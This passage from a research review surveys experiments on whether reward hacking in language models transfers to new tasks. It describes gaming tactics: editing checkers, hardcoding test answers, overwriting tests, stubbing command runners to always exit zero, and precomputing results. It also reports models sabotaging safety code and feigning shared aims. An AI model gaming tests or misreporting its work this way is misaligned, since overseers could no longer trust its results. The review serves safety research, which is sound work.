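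A repair seems to work across more tasks when the tasks are alike. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), researchers built defences against a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested them on stronger ones. On KernelBench, whose tasks all involve writing fast code for graphics chips, the attack success rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 76% and 61% to zero. On Terminal Bench, a much more varied set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell only from 39% to 17%. If this pattern holds, exploits shared across tasks would be more dangerous in training but easier to repair, while exploits specific to one task would have to be fixed task by task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that version 2.1 of Terminal Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a community review.

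After an exploit is removed, a model may do the work honestly, as o3 did, or look for another exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that anyone who reports reward hacking also state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed.

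## Experiments on whether language models carry exploits to new tasks

To test whether reward can teach a model to exploit, researchers train it on tasks where an exploit earns reward, freeze its weights, and count its exploits on tasks it has not seen. Counting exploits on a benchmark alone would not show where the habit came from. These are zero-shot tests, like the ones on altered Atari games. But the exact exploit from training seldom works on the new tasks, so a model that cheats on them has usually found a different one. Most of the experiments therefore measure a general tendency to exploit rather than the transfer of a particular exploit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated training against imperfect graders can turn a shortcut on one task into a broader habit of pursuing whatever the grader rewards. The experiments support this for some models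 and tasks.

### The first studies, in 2024

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that began with flattery and became steadily more serious. In a small fraction of attempts, the model then altered the code that computed its own reward, which it had not been trained to do.

In *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*, Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) rewarded GPT-3.5 Turbo for exploits in four sets of multiple-choice questions, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion. The model wrote five answers to each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. After 15 rounds, it hacked 2.6 times as often on four other sets of questions. The rise ranged from 1 percentage point on an email-assistant task to 19 points on a code-selection task. The model's written reasoning also referred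 more often to what the user believed and how its answer would be graded, which could help with exploits on many tasks.

Some of the rise may have been unrelated to exploits. In a related experiment, the researchers fine-tuned some copies of the model on examples of exploits and others on honest, harmless answers. The honest answers also increased hacking in most settings, perhaps because almost any fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. The examples of exploits raised hacking by a factor of only 1.3 to 2 compared with the better of two baselines, honest fine-tuning and no fine-tuning.

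Exploits also failed to transfer to some tasks. A model fine-tuned only on sycophantic answers hacked more on every other dataset except code selection and the email assistant, which were the least like its training data. Putting 20 examples in the prompt, without changing the weights, had little effect on the four test sets. The exploits were also easy, since a model could commit one by picking the wrong option, and at least half of the training prompts allowed them. Later studies of models that write code have found much larger increases.

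### From a number puzzle to programming problems

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained models on a number puzzle. A model has to combine, say, 6, 83, 96 and 10 into an expression that equals 57, using each number once. It receives one file for the expression and another with the program that checks it, and may edit both, so it can earn the reward by changing the target to a number it can reach or by making the checker accept anything. The researchers kept the original puzzle, so they could tell exactly when a model had earned the reward without solving it.

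Of eight small models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat with this exploit and six got better at the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the models that hadn't learned it on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which happened to cheat. After reinforcement learning, one of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated more than 96% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated.

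The researchers tested three models zero-shot on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and the harder LeetCode. Each problem came in the puzzle's two-file format, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests had cheated by copying expected answers or returning a constant. The table shows the share of these passing solutions that that model judged to be cheating.

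| Model | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, after training on the puzzle | LeetCode, after training on the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 4% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3% | 38% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% (after fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning) | 17% | 10% |

The judge agreed with human annotators on 75% to 97% of solutions, depending on the model and benchmark, so the exact figures are uncertain. The rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, so it also rises if a model solves fewer problems honestly. That is unlikely to explain most of the change, because if Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had cheated no more often than before, its honest solutions would have had to fall by about 95% to raise the rate from 3% to 38%.

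On the puzzle, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the checker, and on HumanEval it hardcoded answers. One HumanEval problem was to find the largest number that divides n and is smaller than n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1. The trained model's program returned 1 for every input, with a comment that this would make the test pass. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models learned a disposition to exploit rewards rather than a particular technique.

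The example supports these claims, but the figures support them less than it might seem. The judge's instructions defined cheating as hardcoding, so the figures could not include any other form of cheating. The test prompts also closely resembled the puzzle's prompt, and both included the statement that only a passing test would earn reward.

Khalifa and colleagues think the rates are lower on LeetCode because its difficulty makes hacks harder to carry out. This may not be right, because copying three visible answers takes no more skill on a hard problem than on an easy one. Thaman found the opposite pattern, with more exploits when the honest work was longer.

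In a separate run, the exploit hardly transferred even within the puzzle. The training prompt described the loophole and how to use it, a technique called inoculation prompting, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B exploited it nearly every time. When the researchers removed the description but left the loophole in place, both models almost stopped. The models seem to have learned to exploit the checker only when the prompt described the exploit.

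### Loopholes in regulations

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied exploits of legal and institutional rules rather than computer code. They built 72 simulated institutions. Of these, 32 use real regulations with later amendments removed, 20 are synthetic and contain planted loopholes, and 20 retell the synthetic ones in fictional worlds. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules and the scoring criteria and writes a plan, and a second language model works out what the plan would achieve. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the simulation adds a rule that closes it, so the model has to find another.

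In a simulation of airline ticketing, for example, the trained model recommended "hidden city" tickets, which are cheaper because the traveller's real destination is only a stop on a longer route, and the traveller skips the last flight. The model also specified carry-on luggage, since checked bags would go on to the end of the route.

Liu and colleagues measured the share of known loopholes that a model found. A model trained directly on the synthetic or fictional rules found 52% of the loopholes in each set. The best checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) of a model trained only on the historical rules beat that result by more than 15 percentage points on each set.

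Direct training was a weak baseline on the fictional set. By sampling many plans, the untrained model found 61% of the loopholes there and 44% in the synthetic set. The best checkpoint therefore beat plain sampling by at least 22 points on the synthetic rules but perhaps only about 7 on the fictional ones. Reporting the best of several checkpoints also inflates the result. The two sets are not fully independent tests, because the fictional rules keep the loopholes of the synthetic ones.

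The experiment shows that a general skill at finding exploits transfers. The model was asked to get the highest score in every simulation, and Liu and colleagues did not measure whether training also made it more inclined to choose a loophole over an honest plan.

### New types of exploit in similar coding problems

EleutherAI measured how well models find exploits separately from how often they use them without being told to look. Its coding problems have 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the inputs from which the grader computes the expected answers. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still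 exploited the grader in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

Fine-tuning improved Qwen's hacking on the unseen types only when the researchers asked it to hack, which is close to a null result for its inclination to hack without being asked.

EleutherAI had also tried reinforcement learning without any examples, mainly on the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3. These models learned to hack very slowly if at all, and some of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that passed because the tests were incomplete. By contrast, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) found in *Steering RL Training* that the smaller Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its own tests in every run, within about 100 training steps, and then did so 79% of the time.

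Task design may explain the difference. Overwriting a single function worked on every problem given to Qwen3-4B, so each success reinforced the same move. EleutherAI's problems divided the reward among 26 exploits. The shared-flaw view would predict this difference in results, though the two experiments also used different models and training settings.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit and tested it on 10 others. The exploit rate on the unseen types rose from 0.03% after the first training step to 61% late in training. The rate never exceeded 10% in two comparison models, one fine-tuned on ordinary benchmark data and one on examples of other misbehaviour.

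The model's reasoning suggests that its early exploits were mostly accidents. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 63% of 56 exploits didn't mention cheating, bypassing or anything similar, and the resulting code happened to trigger the flaw. At a later checkpoint, only 17% of 192 exploits lacked such words. A model can therefore start by exploiting a flaw accidentally and later do so on purpose, though in this experiment examples of exploits, rather than reward, caused the change.

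EleutherAI cautions that the training and test problems were very similar in style and format. Each problem also contained a hint with enough information to carry out its exploit. The follow-up provides good evidence that a tendency to hack can spread from one type of exploit to another within a family of tasks, but very little evidence about tasks outside that family.

### Reinforcement learning on many exploits

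In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B by reinforcement learning on many kinds of coding task with loopholes, without giving them any examples of hacking. The models learned to change settings so that no tests ran, to overwrite test files, and to import a library that they were supposed to rewrite.

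The researchers designed one group of tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them. The only convention the tasks shared was that each test was a command that exited with code zero if it passed. Both models found a way to exploit this by replacing the programs that run commands with dummies that always exit with zero, though neither model came to rely on it. Varying the tasks did not protect against a flaw they all shared, as with the buildings that all let a robot slide along walls.

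On tasks outside training, both models attempted exploits much more often than before and succeeded more often. The tests included ImpossibleBench, where the tests are faulty and a model can pass only by cheating, and a chess game against the program Stockfish in which the model can cheat. In another task, the researchers expected the model to speed up a computation by obtaining more processors than it was allowed, but it mostly calculated long results in advance and reused them while the timer ran. Yudelson and Ivanov count this among the exploits they had not expected, but they also list precomputing answers before a timer starts among the tricks from training, so it may be zero-shot transfer of one exploit rather than a new discovery.

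The models were poor at finding exploits in less familiar tasks. They often tried their first idea and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have searched the file system for the program that calculated the reward. They rarely did, but when they did, they exploited it successfully. The increases were largest on coding tasks and tasks where the scoring was easy to guess.

Yudelson and Ivanov's best guess is that the models learned strategies that work in many settings, such as reading the test file and returning the expected output, but only a slight drive to use them. A strong general drive to seek reward should have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever an exploit was available. The inference is reasonable, but they note that a small penalty for long answers during training may have discouraged the models from exploring. They also cannot rule out that longer or better training would have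 produced a stronger drive.

### From exploits to other misconduct

Other researchers have tested whether a model that learns to hack also misbehaves where there is no obvious reward to gain. This effect is broader than any of the three meanings of transfer, because the misbehavior need not be an exploit.

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on short conversations in which an assistant exploits a harmless task, often one unrelated to computers. The models then hacked more on unseen tasks, including more realistic ones with more serious exploits. Some also misbehaved in other ways. Because the training data consisted mostly of deliberate demonstrations of hacking, the experiment shows how hacking spreads once a model has learned it, but not how reward produces it.

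Anthropic's study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), used coding environments from the company's real training. The researchers told the models about the exploits beforehand, in the prompt or in synthetic training documents. Models that learned to hack went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety-related code and pretend to share their developers' aims. Preventing the hacking, adding varied safety training and inoculation prompts all reduced these effects.

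In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated this at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families. The training tasks were programming-contest problems with three known exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits and asked the model not to use them, yet all four models learned to use them in most runs. In the other, the models first trained on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts about the exploits, and only the two Olmo models then learned to hack.

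The wider effects were inconsistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned behaviour over six tests. The average was 4% to 6% in the worst runs with prompts. With documents, it reached 12.8% in one run of the smaller Olmo model, mostly because the rate was 65% on a test that gives the model a chance to frame a colleague.

For comparison, the researchers gave copies of each model the same reinforcement learning with the exploits disabled. In the version with documents, the larger Olmo model behaved clearly worse than its copy. The difference was less certain for the smaller Olmo model because its copy had also become somewhat worse. In two of the four models, the documents increased misconduct even before reinforcement learning. When the researchers accidentally combined documents and prompts, the largest GPT-OSS model behaved better than its comparison models, while the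 other three behaved worse than theirs.

Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models the same six tests and found almost no misconduct. They tried to provoke misconduct by adding, midway through training, a prompt that called hacking terrible and evil. Hacking fell and then rose again, but the models' behaviour on the tests did not change. By contrast, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports independently replicating the wider misconduct, with four or five runs per condition. Training in environments built to resist hacking reduced the effect.

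One possible explanation is that documents about hacking lead a model to treat it as a single trait, associated with a malicious character, while a model that finds exploits for itself learns separate skills. But Anthropic also found misconduct in models that had read about the exploits only in the prompt, so the documents are not necessary for it. Either way, a model's willingness to frame a colleague is weak evidence of whether it will game the next grader, since Yudelson and Ivanov's models became frequent hackers without showing that willingness.

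### Other explanations for the increases

The most obvious weakness of these experiments is that the training and test tasks are often similar. *Countdown-Code* kept the same file format, EleutherAI kept the same kind of problem, and Liu and colleagues kept the same simulation. A better test changes the subject as well as the exploit. The 2024 study did this by moving from sycophancy to code selection, and found no transfer. Yudelson and Ivanov found more hacking on the parts of *School of Reward Hacks* that do not involve software, but the effect was weaker than on coding tasks. Their results suggest that hacking declines as tasks become less like those used in training, but still extends beyond programming.

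Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, offer indirect evidence that hacks in different domains involve some of the same internal activity in a model. They recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B during coding tasks and found the direction that best separated passages where it planned a hack from those where it declined one. Limiting activity in that direction reduced hacking on both coding tasks and tasks in ordinary language. However, they did not train the model to hack and then look for a change. The direction may also reflect general carefulness, because its opposite end corresponds to words such as "confirm" and "correct".

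Another objection is that many of the models saw examples of hacking before anyone rewarded them for it. In *Countdown-Code*, when the researchers removed the cheating solutions, fewer than 200 in all, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly cheated at any point in reinforcement learning. The examples also influenced which exploit the models used. Models that learned from them disabled the checker, while a model that learned from reward alone changed the target number.

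This objection matters less in practice than it sounds, because o4-mini produced those examples without anyone asking it to cheat, and developers often train models on the output of other models. But such experiments cannot show what reward does on its own. Yudelson and Ivanov's design answers the objection directly. Wong and colleagues' results also show that models don't need examples to learn an exploit. The models in IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* didn't need them either, since they came across exploits by chance and then used them more and more.

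The possibility that training merely brings out a habit the model already had is harder to rule out. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) allowed two small models to rewrite the tests for programming problems but never suggested it. Both models tried to rewrite them from the first steps of training. Most attempts failed because the rewritten tests still checked the answer and the models' programs could not pass them. The models went back to trying to solve the problems, had little success, and then learned to replace the tests with statements that always passed.

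The models may not have been trying to cheat at first, since a model trained on a lot of code might write new tests out of habit. But these first attempts gave reinforcement learning a behavior to reinforce. Wu and Tang also used sentences unrelated to programming to find a direction in the models' internal activity that corresponds to taking shortcuts. Activity in this direction rose along with hacking, while the direction itself barely changed during training. This suggests that the models came to use a concept they already had.

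Comparing hacking rates before and after training can show that the rate changed, but not that exploits during training caused the change. Thaman's comparison of DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero has this limitation, because it does not show whether R1-Zero was rewarded for exploits during training or simply became more persistent through reinforcement learning.

The best control is a model that receives the same kind of training without an exploit that raises its reward. Golechha and colleagues' copies with the exploits disabled provide such a control, though the researchers used them to measure misconduct in general. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses Yudelson and Ivanov's hackable tasks and adds a control trained for the same 50 steps on ordinary bug-fixing. The software restores the original tests before grading the control's work, so the control gains nothing by editing them. The researchers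 also checked whether the models still gave usable answers, and excluded one model trained on exploits because only 11% of its answers to *School of Reward Hacks* were usable, which would have made its hacking rate almost meaningless.

*Countdown-Code* provides a partial control by varying the reward for cheating. Some runs subtracted part of the reward when a model cheated on the puzzle. As this penalty increased, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode. All these runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same puzzle, so the reward for cheating, not just reinforcement learning in general, must have caused much of the cheating on the new tasks. This is the clearest causal evidence of transfer in the experiments described here, although it concerns one model and closely related tasks.

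### How the results differ from the game record

Unlike the Go adversary, language models can adjust to a new setting. A model trained to disable a checker went on to hardcode answers, and no game agent did anything similar. Even the CoinRun agent that ran past the moved coin was only repeating its old behavior in new levels.

These results are evidence against applying the environment-bound view to language models, since several models found a new exploit where the old one did not apply. The view still fits some of the results. For example, Qwen 3 32B rarely hacked unless prompted, and the puzzle exploit almost disappeared when its description was removed.

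The shared-flaw view better predicts where the hacking will reappear. For example, reading the expected output works in any task that leaves it readable. Yudelson and Ivanov's toolkit fits this view well. But shared flaws cannot explain why GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B exploited their graders at rates that differed by a factor of five or more, since both models were fine-tuned on the same examples and faced the same graders.

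That difference favours the weak-evidence view, because nothing in the game record would have helped predict which of the two models would hack unprompted. But the two views are compatible here, since a model's prior training can affect how readily it looks for exploits, and the flaws that tasks share affect how often it finds one.
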